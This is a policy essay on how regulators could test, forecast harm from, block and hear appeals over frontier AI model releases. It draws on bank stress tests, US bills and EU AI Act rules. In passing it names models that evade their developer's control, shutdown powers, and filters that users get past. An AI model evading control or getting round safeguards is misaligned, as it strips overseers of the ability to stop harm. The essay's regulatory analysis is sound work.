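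Once a regulator has blocked a model, nobody finds out whether it would have caused the predicted harm. The regulator should also make smaller predictions that it can check on the models it allows. It might predict that skilled outsiders will need at least 40 hours to get past a new product's filters, or that fewer than ten customers a month will try to use it to attack a hospital. If these predictions are often wrong, there is little reason to trust the regulator's predictions about rarer and larger harms.

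### How the Federal Reserve predicts bank losses

The closest precedent for disputing an official prediction comes from banking. After the financial crisis of 2007–09, Congress told the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, to test whether large banks could survive a severe recession. These stress tests now cover banks with at least $100 billion in assets, and the largest banks take them every year.

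The central bank makes up a recession, with figures for things such as unemployment and house prices. It feeds these figures and each bank's own data into 21 connected models. The models project the bank's income and losses over nine quarters, then use these to project its capital, which is roughly the shareholders' money that can absorb losses.

The result sets a binding requirement called the stress capital buffer. The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) defines it as the fall from the starting capital ratio to the lowest projected ratio, plus a year of planned dividends, with a minimum of 2.5%. Suppose a bank starts with capital worth 12% of its risk-weighted assets, the models project a low of 9.1%, and its planned dividends equal 0.5%. Its buffer is then 2.9 + 0.5 = 3.4%, or $17 billion if it has $500 billion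 in risk-weighted assets. A bank that uses any of its buffer faces limits on dividends and bonuses.

The Federal Reserve predicts what a bank would lose in a hypothetical recession, without claiming that the recession will happen. An AI regulator could limit its predictions in the same way. It could specify an attacker, such as a group of three people with $50,000 and no laboratory training, and predict what they could do with the model. The developer and the regulator could then argue about the model without first agreeing on how many such groups exist.

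### The banks' lawsuit and the new rules

For years the Federal Reserve published its scenarios but kept most details of its models secret. On 24 December 2024 five business groups, led by the Bank Policy Institute (2024), sued it in a federal court in Ohio. They argued that the models had the force of law, so the Federal Reserve had to publish them for public comment before using them, and that secret standards denied banks fair notice. They did not object to stress tests or to the buffer.

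One of their examples was operational risk, which covers losses from events such as fraud and cyberattacks. It made up 22% of all projected losses in the 2024 test, yet the central bank did not tell banks how much of their own projected loss came from it. Banks could appeal their results, but according to the complaint they rarely succeeded. The groups blamed the secrecy, since a bank would struggle to show that a model is wrong without seeing it.

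The day before the lawsuit, the Federal Reserve had promised greater transparency in a press release, *Due to evolving legal landscape & changes in the framework* (2024). The groups welcomed this but sued anyway, because a deadline for challenging some of the rules was about to pass. In May 2025 both sides asked the judge to pause the case, according to Law360's *Bank Policy Institute et al v. Board of Governors*. No ruling on the main claims seems to have followed. The case therefore does not establish that an American agency must publish the models behind its predictions, although the threat of such a ruling probably helped change the Federal Reserve's mind.

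In October 2025 the central bank released its models' equations, variables and coefficients, along with their assumptions and known limitations. It proposed to publish this documentation every year and to answer public comments on any important change before using it. It did not publish the results of its internal validation, which checks whether the models work, but asked the public whether it should. An AI regulator that copied this arrangement would not publish the information a developer most needs, because figures such as a sensitivity of 90% are validation results.

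Opening the models to comment took time. In February 2026 the Federal Reserve voted to leave banks' existing buffers in place until 2027, when it could calculate new ones with models that reflected the comments (Federal Reserve, 2026). It generally ran the 2026 test on the previous year's models, according to its *Supervisory Stress Test Methodology* (2026).

The Federal Reserve Board approved the final stress test rules on 30 September by six votes to one, as Campbell (2026) reports in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*. The rules are largely similar to the proposals, according to *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade*, a Brazilian news article from TNOnline. The public can now comment each year on the scenarios and on important model changes. From 2028, the Fed will average each bank's two latest results. It expects the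 rules to make buffers about 50% less volatile from year to year, with little effect on the total capital that banks need.

### Open models and the fear of gaming

The central bank had earlier kept its models secret because it feared that banks would game them. A bank that knew the formula could change its business to improve its test result without reducing its real risks. Banks might also all buy the assets that scored well in the models, and then lose money on them at the same time.

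The business groups replied that following a legal standard is good, that supervisors can catch banks that cheat, and that a model banks can game needs fixing. Stephen Miran, then a governor of the central bank, made a similar argument for disclosure, writing that the test "has not yet faced the rigorous testing that disclosure and public comment will provide", according to American Banker's *Fed proposal would publish full stress test models*.

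Governor Michael Barr has been the main opponent of disclosing the models. In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, Barr (2025) expects banks to move into assets whose risks the models underestimate, and to make their balance sheets look better just for the test. He also expects the models to get weaker over time, because banks will object to every part that raises their requirements and keep quiet about the parts that are too lenient. If disclosure turns out to be a mistake, the central bank cannot make the published details secret again.

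Barr backed one of his concerns with figures showing that changes to three groups of models, which the central bank proposed alongside the disclosure, would have raised projected capital by about $115 billion in the 2024 or 2025 test. The proposal presented changes to another model, for banks' income, as largely offsetting this increase, but Barr doubted the offset would last. He also saw the frozen buffers as proof that public comment slows the tests. Barr (2026) called the buffers outdated in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test* and voted against keeping them. He preferred to tie capital requirements less directly to the test results, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fed’s Barr Offers Alternative Reforms to Big-Bank Stress Test* (2025).

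It is too early to say who is right about gaming, because the first test to use the revised models will take place in 2027. The frozen buffers are evidence of delay, but the delay may be a one-off result of opening 21 models at once.

For AI, some links are easier to game than others. A developer cannot train its model to change the number of criminal gangs or the quality of a hospital's defences, so the regulator can publish its assumptions about these with little risk, except where the assumptions rely on secret intelligence. The safeguard link is easier to game, so the regulator should publish how it uses the testers' results but keep changing the tricks the testers try, as with hidden test items.

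Barr's ratchet could weaken an AI regulator's prediction method too. To counter it, the regulator could pay hospitals and public health agencies for some of the time they spend on comments. It could also run the old and new versions of its method on the same past models and publish how many warnings each version produces. Outsiders could then at least see whether the number falls after every round of comments.

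Public comments should concern the general method, which the regulator could revise once a year. For a particular model, the developer would get the completed prediction and have a short period to dispute any link in it.

Economists can check the models used in bank stress tests against decades of data on loans that went bad, including in the 2007–09 crisis. AI regulators have no similar record of attacks with frontier models. A regulator that published a very exact prediction would be claiming knowledge it does not have, so it should give a range and explain what would narrow it.

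### Who has to prove each link

It would be fairer to place the burden of proof for each link on whoever can best supply the evidence than to require certainty from either side. A regulator that had to prove a release would certainly cause harm could act only after a disaster, and a developer that had to prove its model could never cause harm could release nothing.

The regulator should have to show that the test is a reasonable guide to the real world, because it designed or approved the test and can run trials that no single company would pay for. It should also have to describe a plausible attacker. Under its new rules, the Federal Reserve tests banks with large trading businesses against two market shocks and counts whichever loss is larger. An AI regulator could follow this model by making one prediction for a novice attacker and another for a well-funded group, then using the worse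 of the two.

The developer should have to show that its safeguards work, because it built them and has the records of how people try to get around them. Once the regulator has proved its links, it could presume that the model is dangerous until the developer proves otherwise. In the hospital example, the developer would have to supply good evidence that its filters stop 99% of attempts.

Missing evidence should count against the side that failed to provide it. The Federal Reserve already does this with banks. If a bank's data on a group of loans is still too poor after a request to correct it, the Fed assigns a high loss rate, for example one at the 90th percentile of its projections for other banks. An AI regulator could assume that a developer's filter is weak if the developer refused to let anyone test it. The regulator, in turn, should not be able to rely on a warning from its own test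 if it will not reveal how accurate that test is.

The strength of proof required should depend on what the regulator does with the prediction. A bank that does poorly on a stress test has to hold more capital but stays open, so a modest error in the test's models costs it a modest amount. An error would also do limited harm if the prediction led only to closer monitoring or a stricter filter. Keeping an AI model off the market is much harsher, so the law would need a stricter standard of proof, and a court would then have to decide how far to trust the regulator's forecast.

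## Deciding on release: standards, deadlines and powers to block

A regulator with a test result and a forecast of harm still needs a legal standard for how much harm is too much, the power to stop a model, and a deadline for using that power. Members of Congress proposed several versions of each in 2026, but Congress enacted none of them. The European Commission can already keep a model off the EU market, although its standard is much vaguer than those in the American proposals.

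### How much risk is too much

The FRONTIER Act sets different standards for private verifiers and the government. Verifiers decide whether a very large developer has reduced its risks to an acceptable level, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. They must consider the size and probability of each.

Suppose a verifier values a model's benefits at $10 billion a year and thinks there is a 2% chance each year of a cyberattack that would cost $300 billion. The expected loss is $6 billion a year, so the model passes. At 4%, the expected loss would be $12 billion and the model would fail. Few people could estimate the chance precisely enough to tell 2% from 4%. In the hospital example, the forecast ranged from one takeover every five years to three a year.

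Weighing benefits makes sense because a model that helps researchers find new antibiotics justifies more risk than one that writes slightly better advertisements. But the bill doesn't specify how to compare deaths with higher productivity, or whether a benefit counts if a rival's model already provides it. The people who bear the risk may also get none of the benefit, such as a patient in a hospital under attack who has never used the model.

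The government's standard leaves benefits out. The Secretary of Commerce can stop a model only if it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", which requires a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. Anthropic's own draft bill uses the same figures, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which relays a Politico report of 16 October. The two differ in the causes they cover:

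- Anthropic's draft covers biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that evade their developer's control.
- The FRONTIER Act also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and acts by an unsupervised model that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person committed them.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

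A numerical threshold is easier to apply than a weighing of benefits, but it can miss harm spread across many incidents. The FRONTIER Act counts only harm from "a single incident". If criminals used a model to attack 100 hospitals, and each attack cost $50 million and injured ten people, the total would be $5 billion and 1,000 people injured. Yet no single attack would reach the Act's threshold for damage or injuries, unless a court treated the whole campaign as one incident. Counting expected harm over a year would close this gap and keep the threshold numerical.

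The word "imminent" is harder to fix. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending". The Secretary could argue that a model able to help someone make a pathogen presents that risk from the day of its release. The developer would reply that "imminent" must limit which risks count, and that a weapon that takes months to make is not about to hurt anyone. If a court agreed with the developer, the Secretary could do little about biological weapons until someone was close to using one. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes private verification, supports the bill but wants the government to have tools for closing gaps earlier, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent".

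EU law sets no casualty figure. The AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models that significantly affects the EU market and can spread widely. The effect can come from a model's reach or from foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. This definition would easily cover the 100 hospitals. It might also cover a model that spreads political falsehoods, which neither American text would cover. But a developer can't tell from the definition whether its model is too dangerous to release, so the Commission would need to publish its own thresholds before it could fairly rely on a test score.

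### Who can stop a model

The proposals also give the decision to very different people.

| Source of the power | Who decides | Condition | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | European Commission | A restriction is necessary and appropriate | In force |
| Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, Article 5(3) | European Commission | Urgent risk of serious damage, and an apparent breach of the AI Act | In force |
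| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk | Bill, under revision |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge in Washington, at the Commerce Department's request | Foreseeable, imminent risk above the harm threshold | Draft |
| American AI Security Act | NSA, through recommendations that the developer must carry out | The NSA's review of weapons and cyber abilities | Bill |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Department of Homeland Security | An incident has already happened | Bill |
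| Senate draft | The government | The model is unsafe | Under negotiation |

Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a developer to comply with the Act, to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can ask a developer to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. These are formally requests, but the Commission can fine a developer that ignores one.

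Article 5(3) of the European Commission's regulation allows an interim measure ordering a developer to keep a model off the market before the Commission opens formal proceedings. The Commission must find an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act protects. It must also make a "prima facie" finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence looks sufficient at first sight.

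That second condition limits the power more than it may seem to. Suppose a developer ran every test the Code of Practice asks for, reported the results honestly and strengthened its filters, and an outsider then found that the model could still take over hospital networks. The danger would be urgent, but there might be no infringement. The Commission could argue that the developer had failed to reduce a systemic risk, as Article 55 requires, but a developer that had followed the Code would have a reasonable defence. The power also comes from a procedural regulation, not the AI Act itself, so a developer might claim that the Commission had gone beyond what the Act allows.

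In the United States, the main disagreement is over who has to go to court. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a judge before anyone could stop the model. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that under the Senate draft the government could block a release and the company could then challenge the decision in federal court. The model would probably stay available during the court case under Anthropic's draft, but probably not under the Senate draft.

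Anthropic has an obvious reason to prefer a judge, since the government forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. Its draft would also bar every other federal agency from suspending a model. Judges don't have to win elections or please rival companies. But few judges can assess a dispute about harnesses and token budgets, and a judge can act only if the department files a request. An administration friendly with a developer could choose never to file one.

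The Senate draft's future is uncertain. Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz were negotiating it with Democrat Amy Klobuchar, and in September they had not agreed how much power the government should have. Democrats take control of the Senate in January. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, took no part in those talks and has her own framework. It would have NIST set standards and would require continuous testing by the government and outside groups. The framework leaves enforcement for later, but an aide told Roll Call that penalties could be civil or criminal, depending on the violation (*Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026).

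The AI Kill Switch Act covers models already in use. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after a reported incident, once it had consulted the Commerce Department and intelligence officials. Operators would have 15 days to report an incident, compared with 72 hours under the FRONTIER Act. That is a long time if an AI agent is breaking into hospital networks. The bill's most useful idea is to require companies to keep the technical ability to shut their systems down, because an order to stop would have little effect without it.

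These bills could conflict. The FRONTIER Act would make its own emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Another law could authorise such a restriction only if it expressly referred to that section of the Act. If Congress passed both bills as they stand, Homeland Security might be unable to use its new power in the cases where it mattered most.

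### How an emergency order would work

The FRONTIER Act describes its orders in more detail than any of the other American proposals. An order could stop a model's release, its internal use or even its further development, and it would apply to frontier developers of every size. The procedure runs as follows:

1. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk refers the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can also act without a referral.
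2. The Secretary issues a provisional order on the basis of a preliminary judgement. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless there is no time.
3. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days from that request to decide.
4. The Secretary can then issue a final order, with a written finding and reasons. It lasts 90 days.
5. The Secretary can renew the final order for up to 90 days at a time, but each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that point.

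A provisional order lasts at most 45 days, and the Secretary can issue a final order only while the provisional one is in effect. If the developer asks for a hearing on day 10 and the Secretary decides on day 40, five days remain to issue the final order. A Secretary who misses that deadline cannot issue another provisional order on the same facts, so the developer could release the model. The deadline would press a slow department to act, but five days is very little time to finish a finding that a court may examine line by line.

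Breaking an order would carry a fine of up to $10 million a day. A company with $20 billion in yearly revenue takes in about $55 million a day, so the fine alone might not deter it. The bill therefore adds up to ten years in prison for people who wilfully break an order.

One provision comes close to binding the government to its own tests. If the Secretary has published methods relevant to the danger, the department must apply them to the model and attach the results to its finding. A developer could then check whether the department had used the announced method. But the bill doesn't require the Secretary to publish any methods, and a provisional order doesn't need this assessment. This gives the Secretary a reason not to publish a careful protocol, because doing so would limit the Secretary's freedom. The bill could fix this by allowing final orders only after the Secretary has published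 a method, with an exception for unforeseen dangers.

The larger gap is between the bill's two standards. If a verifier concludes that a model's risks outweigh its benefits but are not imminent, it sends its report to the developer and the Under Secretary. The developer then has 14 days to describe what it has done or plans to do, and the verifier has seven more days to judge whether that is enough. Even if the verifier decides it is not, the Secretary can't issue an emergency order, because the risks aren't imminent. The bill fines developers for missing or misleading reports but not for failing to make a recommended correction, although the Under Secretary's regulations could make some corrections compulsory.

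The bill also gives the government no time to react before a release. The developer's public report is due only at release, so officials could learn about the model on the same day as everyone else. Supporters can reasonably say the bill's main attraction is that ordinary releases would never wait for government approval. This approach would work well if dangers appeared gradually, but badly for a model that could do serious damage in its first week.

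Trahan had not published her redraft by the end of November. Neither Broadband Breakfast nor Lau and colleagues report that her 19 November outline changed the emergency orders.

### Thirty days, and perhaps thirty more

The American AI Security Act, by contrast, would make the developer wait. As MeriTalk describes the bill, a developer would give the NSA access to a covered model, along with information on its training, safety tests and release plans. The agency would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, to look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer could generally release the model only after carrying out the agency's recommendations, unless the government failed to finish the review in time.

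If a developer handed over a model on 1 March, the first deadline would fall on 31 March and the extended one on 30 April. Epoch AI has found that the leading AI model stays ahead for a median of about seven weeks. A developer waiting for permission to release could therefore lose about three fifths of a typical lead to a 30-day review, and all of it to a 60-day review, which would outlast the lead by eleven days.

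This comparison probably overstates the harm from the delay. If every leading developer has to wait the same 30 days, their order stays roughly the same and customers get each model a month later. A developer can also do its own final testing during the review, and the EU Code already recommends at least twenty business days for outside evaluators. The delay would mainly hurt companies whose rivals escape the review, for example foreign developers that don't sell in the United States. The extension is harder to defend than the first 30 days, because a developer can't plan a launch around a month that might be added. The NSA should have to give written reasons for an extension by about day 20 and name the tests it still has to run.

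Both deadlines also depend on when counting begins. A developer could send the model on day 1 and a working password on day 12. The 30 days should start when the evaluator confirms that access works, and pause whenever the developer is at fault for an interruption to the tests.

### What silence should mean

A law that gives a regulator a deadline has to specify what happens if the regulator misses it. Under the American AI Security Act, a missed deadline counts as approval. Similarly, under American merger law, companies that report a large merger can usually complete it after 30 days unless the government asks for more information or goes to court. By contrast, a company can't sell a new drug until the FDA approves it, even if the agency misses its deadline.

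The best argument for treating an agency's silence as consent is that the government then bears the consequences of its own delays. An agency that can block a product by doing nothing has little reason to hire more staff or finish a difficult report. Officials also get far more blame for a disaster they allowed than for a useful product they delayed, so they tend to wait. And an administration that disliked a company could keep its model off the market for months without giving a reason a court could examine.

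Treating silence as consent fails in the cases that matter most. Reviews tend to run late when a model is complicated or the results are strange, so the models released without a finished review will be more worrying than average. Staff shortages also let models through unreviewed. Suppose the NSA can review two models at once and needs 30 days for each. If five developers submit models in the same week, it can finish four reviews before a 60-day deadline. The fifth developer could then release its model untested. If silence meant refusal, that model would have to wait until its review ended on day 90, which would delay the company but be safer for everyone else.

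Refusal by default also gives the developer a reason to help the evaluators. A company that wants to launch will answer their questions quickly and fix broken accounts at night. If consent is the default, the same company benefits when evaluators lose time. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act goes furthest towards default refusal. According to Crowell & Moring, it would pause advanced AI development until a federal agency existed to protect the public, so the pause would continue indefinitely if Congress never created the agency.

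If a regulator misses its deadline, whether its silence counts as consent or refusal should depend mainly on whether anyone can undo the release. If a developer keeps a model on its own servers and a short first test found nothing alarming, silence should count as consent. A mistake would be bad, but the developer could still switch the model off. If the first test put the model over a threshold, or the developer wants to publish the weights, silence should count as refusal. To stop the regulator from abusing this, the law could let the refusal expire after another 60 days unless the regulator gave written reasons that the developer could challenge in court. Even after missing a deadline, the regulator should still be able to finish its tests and act on the results.

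### Releasing a model with conditions

A regulator that can only permit or forbid a release will often choose badly. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary restrict particular users, purposes or types of access, or make a restriction depend on whether certain safeguards are in place. In the hospital example, the Secretary could let the public use a version of the model without a command line and limit the full version to security firms. Another order might apply only while the model's filters stop fewer than 99% of attack requests.

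Conditions like these often protect people nearly as well as a ban and are much less burdensome. The NSA's recommendations would have a similar effect, since the developer could release the model once it had carried them out. The Commission can make a developer's promises binding under Article 93 if the developer offers them during a structured dialogue.

Conditions need checking because filters get weaker as users share new ways around them. The order should specify who repeats the safeguard test, how often, and what the developer must do to have the condition lifted. The FRONTIER Act handles lifting fairly well. Every order must state the criteria for lifting it and describe a correction if one would remove the danger. A developer can apply to have the order lifted at any time, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days.

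Under the bill, a provisional order followed by one final order could keep a model off the market for up to 135 days. The bill sets no limit on renewals, but the Secretary has to justify each one afresh. The EU regulation sets no time limit for interim measures in Article 5(3), so an emergency order from the Commission could last as long as an ordinary one. A limit of 90 days, renewable on new evidence, would be a sensible addition.

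### Reopening a decision

A favourable decision can also go out of date. Under Article 6 of its regulation, the European Commission must close a case if it finds no grounds for a fine, but it can reopen the case later. The listed grounds include the following:

- The measures did not work, or the developer broke a binding commitment.
- The Commission relied on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information.
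- The systemic risk from the model has changed significantly across the EU.

The last ground doesn't require any change to the model. If someone published a free tool that made an existing model three times better at breaking into networks, the Commission could reopen the case even though the developer had done nothing. The American AI Security Act seems weaker here, since MeriTalk's account gives no sign that a discovery about an unchanged model would trigger a new review. The FRONTIER Act would cover such discoveries by giving its verifiers seven days to report that an earlier favourable finding no longer held.

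Developers have reason to fear a case that never ends, especially as the Commission's list of grounds is not exhaustive. A customer may not want to build a product on a model that the regulator could withdraw at any time. The FRONTIER Act's bar on repeated provisional orders offers a good rule. The regulator would have to point to facts materially different from those it had already considered, and a change of minister or bad press would not be enough.

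### Weights that nobody can recall

All of these powers depend on someone still being able to switch the model off. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can cut off every customer at once, within minutes. Once the developer publishes the weights, anyone can download them and run the model on their own computers without any connection to the developer. The developer can delete its copy and ask websites to remove theirs, but it has no list of everyone who has the weights and cannot change their copies. Those people will get later safety updates only if they choose to install them.

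Legal orders can do little about this. An order under the FRONTIER Act would cover modified versions of a model, including fine-tuned or compressed ones, but it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knew of the order and acted together with them. It would not bind a student in another country who had downloaded the weights a month earlier. The Commission's power to recall a model has the same weakness, because the developer can't recall copies it no longer controls.

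Open weights still have benefits. Researchers can study the model's internals, hospitals can run it without sending patient records to anyone, and small companies can build on it cheaply. Most open models are also less capable than the best closed ones, so the added danger is often small. These are good reasons to allow publication, but only after a full evaluation.

A protocol could require developers to offer a model through their own servers for a set period, perhaps 60 days, before they publish its weights. During that time the developer and the regulator would see how people tried to misuse it, and evaluators could finish the fine-tuning tests that matter most for an open release. Losing two months to rivals would be a substantial disadvantage for developers who publish weights, so the rule should apply only to models that come close to a danger threshold in the first test.

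## Challenging evaluators, results and orders

A developer that wants to overturn an evaluation can object to the evaluator, the test, how the evaluator ran it, the regulator's prediction, or the legal order that followed. The table lists these grounds from easiest to hardest, with rough estimates of the time each would take.

| Ground | What the developer has to show | Remedy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
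| Biased or unqualified expert | A conflict of interest or a missing skill | Another expert | Days |
| Defective test | Tasks or scoring rules that give wrong results | Repair the test and score it again | One or two weeks |
| Faulty run | A result that nobody can repeat, or a breach of the protocol | A retest | Two or three weeks |
| Wrong inference | A sound result that does not support the predicted harm | A new prediction | Weeks or months |
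| Unlawful order | A missing legal power or a skipped procedure | A court cancels the order | Months or years |

A protocol should make developers raise objections early if they are easy to resolve before the test. An objection to an expert takes up a few days at that stage, but a developer that saves it until it has seen a bad score can waste a month of work.

### Objecting to an expert

Under Article 3(5) of Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, a developer can send the European Commission "reasoned observations" about an expert who will test its model. The AI Act requires these experts to have relevant expertise, be independent of AI developers, and work diligently, accurately and objectively. A developer could therefore object to a network specialist running a biology test, or to someone who recently worked for a rival.

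Few objections are likely to succeed. The developer has to prove "manifestly and unequivocally" that the expert does not meet the criteria, and even then the Commission may, but need not, end the appointment. A contract with a rival eight months earlier would probably not be enough. The Commission does not have to show the developer the expert's declaration of interests, answer the objection by a set date, or pause the test while it decides. The rule on removing experts also refers to paragraph 4 for these objections instead of paragraph 5. This is presumably a drafting error, but lawyers might argue about it.

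A high standard for removing an expert stops developers from delaying a test by objecting to one expert after another. It makes less sense before the test begins, when an expert is easy to replace. A protocol could give the developer the expert's name and declaration ten working days before the test, allow five days to object, and require only a reasonable doubt at that stage. The stricter standard could apply from the first day of testing. If a conflict of interest came to light later, a second expert could score the transcripts again, which would take much less work than repeating the test.

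### Proving that a test is defective

Even well-known benchmarks contain many faults. Human reviewers screened the 500 programming tasks in SWE-bench Verified before its release. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of these tasks that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. In June, Epoch AI released a corrected version of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems, after finding errors in 42% of them.

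OpenAI found the 59.4% fault rate in the 138 tasks where faults were most likely. The 82 faulty tasks are about 16% of the full set. The FrontierMath figure covers the whole collection, but an error in a problem does not always change a model's score. Still, a regulator that has never audited its own test should expect to find faults in it.

The faults in OpenAI's audit made models look less capable than they were. In a test for dangerous abilities, a fault like that helps the developer, so the developer has no reason to report it. If only developers raise objections, the regulator will hear about and fix the faults that raise scores, but not those that lower them. Barr fears that public comment will weaken bank stress tests in the same way.

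Suppose a test has 40 hacking tasks and a limit of 10%, and a model succeeds at six tasks (15%). The developer proves that three of the six were faulty, for instance because the scoring program counted a failed break-in as a success. Without those three tasks, the score is 3 out of 37, or 8.1%, and the model passes. The regulator then checks the 34 tasks that the model failed. It finds five that rejected correct solutions, repairs them and runs them again, and the model succeeds at two. The score is now 5 out of 37, or 13.5%, which is over the limit again.

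A successful objection should therefore lead to an audit of every task, not just the ones the developer disputes. The auditors can try a known solution on each task and also run a program that does nothing, which should fail. They should also correct the scores of other models that took the same test. Independent researchers can help by reporting faults in the practice tasks and in hidden tasks that the regulator has retired.

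Some complaints about a test don't concern a defect. If a simulated hospital has no staff watching for intruders, the scoring can still be accurate, and the dispute is about what the score predicts. If the evaluator used a tool that the protocol never mentioned, the developer's complaint is about fair notice.

### When the two sides get different results

Suppose the regulator's evaluator uses the model in ten attempts to take over the simulated hospital network, and six succeed. The developer repeats the test, and one attempt in ten succeeds. If the limit is one success in ten attempts, the model fails on the regulator's result and passes on the developer's.

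Fisher's exact test shows how easily chance could produce such a gap. Seven of the 20 attempts succeeded, and there are 77,520 ways to choose seven attempts from 20. In 2,220 of these, the regulator gets at least six of the seven successes. In another 2,220, the developer does. If both sides were measuring the same success rate, the chance of a split at least this uneven would be:

*p* = (2,220 + 2,220) / 77,520 ≈ 0.057

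Scientists usually want *p* below 0.05 before they rule out chance, so this evidence falls just short. The gap is still suspicious, and the two sides may have run different tests, but there are too few attempts to be sure. If each side made 20 attempts and succeeded at the same rates, 12 times and 2 times, *p* would fall to about 0.002, and chance would be a poor explanation.

The regulator might argue that the model fails anyway, because the combined results give a success rate of 7 in 20, with a 95% interval of about 18 to 57%, which is well above the limit. But combining the results makes sense only if both sides ran the same test, which the developer denies. Perhaps the evaluator's scoring program counted partial takeovers, or the developer used a smaller token budget.

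More attempts on two separate set-ups would show that the set-ups differ, but not which one is right. A joint retest could work like this:

1. Both sides check the hash of the frozen checkpoint and exchange the transcripts of all 20 attempts. Reviewers who do not know which side ran an attempt score it again. If they find a broken tool or a wrong score, this may settle the dispute.
2. The two sides build one harness with the tools and token budget that the protocol requires, and test it with a known solution.
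3. A referee from another evaluation organisation sets the number of new attempts in advance, for example 100.
4. Each side runs 50 of them in a sealed network while the other watches. The referee decides the order at random.
5. Only the new attempts count. Neither side can ask for another retest unless it proves that someone broke these rules.

If the two halves still give very different results, the referee has to find out why before anyone uses them.

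The burden of proof matters in a retest too. With 100 attempts, a developer that must show with 95% confidence that its model is under the 10% limit can have no more than 4 successes. A regulator that must show the model is over the limit needs at least 16. If the retest produces 9 successes, neither side could prove its case, so the side with the burden of proof loses.

Such a retest is quick compared with a lawsuit. At a million tokens a minute, 100 attempts of up to 50 million tokens each take at most three and a half days. The protocol could allow ten working days for the whole procedure, including setup. An unreleased model would stay unreleased during that time, while a model already on sale could stay available with temporary restrictions. The developer could pay a deposit, refunded if the retest changed the outcome, to discourage requests made only to gain time.

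### Answering the Commission's preliminary findings

No EU rule gives a developer the right to a retest like this. Its main opportunity to dispute a result comes when the European Commission plans to fine it, because the Commission must first send the developer its preliminary findings and let it respond. Under Article 7 of the regulation, the developer must have at least 21 days to do so. The response can be up to 50 pages of up to 4,700 characters each, or about 40,000 words, excluding annexes that contain only evidence. That should be enough room to explain a technical fault.

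Time is a bigger problem. Under Article 8, the developer can see the Commission's file only after receiving the findings. If the Commission had the developer's logging switched off during the test, the developer may have no record of its own. Suppose the developer gets the transcripts on day 3, and its experts take a week to find a likely scoring error. A retest that began on day 10 and took ten working days would end on day 24, three days after the deadline. The Commission can ignore late evidence, although the developer can ask for an extension under Article 13.

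The Commission could avoid much of this by giving the developer the transcripts and scores soon after the test, before deciding whether to start proceedings. The developer might then spot an obvious mistake, which would save both sides a case. Early disclosure could warn a dishonest company about what the Commission suspects, but by then the evaluators already have their results.

### Can the developer's own engineers contest a test?

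A developer can challenge the Commission's findings, but it may not see enough of the evidence to do so well. It receives every document that the findings mention, with other people's business secrets and other confidential information blacked out. Normally, only outside lawyers, economists and technical experts whom the developer has named to the Commission can see the file without redactions, and they must not pass on what they read to the developer's staff.

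This arrangement comes from cases in which a company's file contains its competitors' secrets, and it works reasonably well for prices and contracts. But contesting a model test requires knowing both the test tasks and how the model works. The Commission could well treat hidden test tasks as confidential, so the engineers who understand the model wouldn't know what the evaluators asked it to do. The outside experts would see the tasks without knowing how the model works. For example, OpenAI explained why GPT-5.6 Sol had scored so low on ARC Prize's puzzles, and an outside expert with only the transcripts might have missed the cause.

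Once the outside experts get access, they have one week to request a version of a document that the developer's staff can read, or to ask the Commission to admit more outside experts. The Commission should agree only in exceptional cases, when the developer cannot properly defend itself otherwise. It can also withhold a document from the outside experts in exceptional cases, if disclosure would do more harm than good.

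Another exception, which could cause more trouble, denies the developer any right to see internal documents of the Commission or its scientific panel. The regulation does not specify whether these include transcripts from tests that the Commission's own staff ran. A developer could reasonably argue that a transcript is evidence, not an internal document. The Commission must in any case supply the documents it mentions, but the most useful transcripts may be the ones it leaves out. If the findings describe six successful attacks but the evaluators made 60 attempts, the developer needs the transcripts of all 60.

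A protocol could solve most of this by retiring a hidden task once the regulator relies on it to punish a company. The regulator would show the task and every related transcript to a few named engineers at the company, then replace the task in future tests. Good tasks are expensive to replace, but few cases are likely to get this far. Dangerous tasks would still go only to a reviewer with a security clearance.

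### Article 94 and the EU courts

The 21-day procedure applies only to fines. When the Commission wants to restrict a model or have it withdrawn, the developer has to rely on Article 94 of the AI Act, which gives developers of general-purpose models the procedural rights in Article 18 of the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance. The Commission must normally give the developer at least ten working days to respond before it makes a decision. It must then state the exact grounds for the decision and tell the developer how to challenge it.

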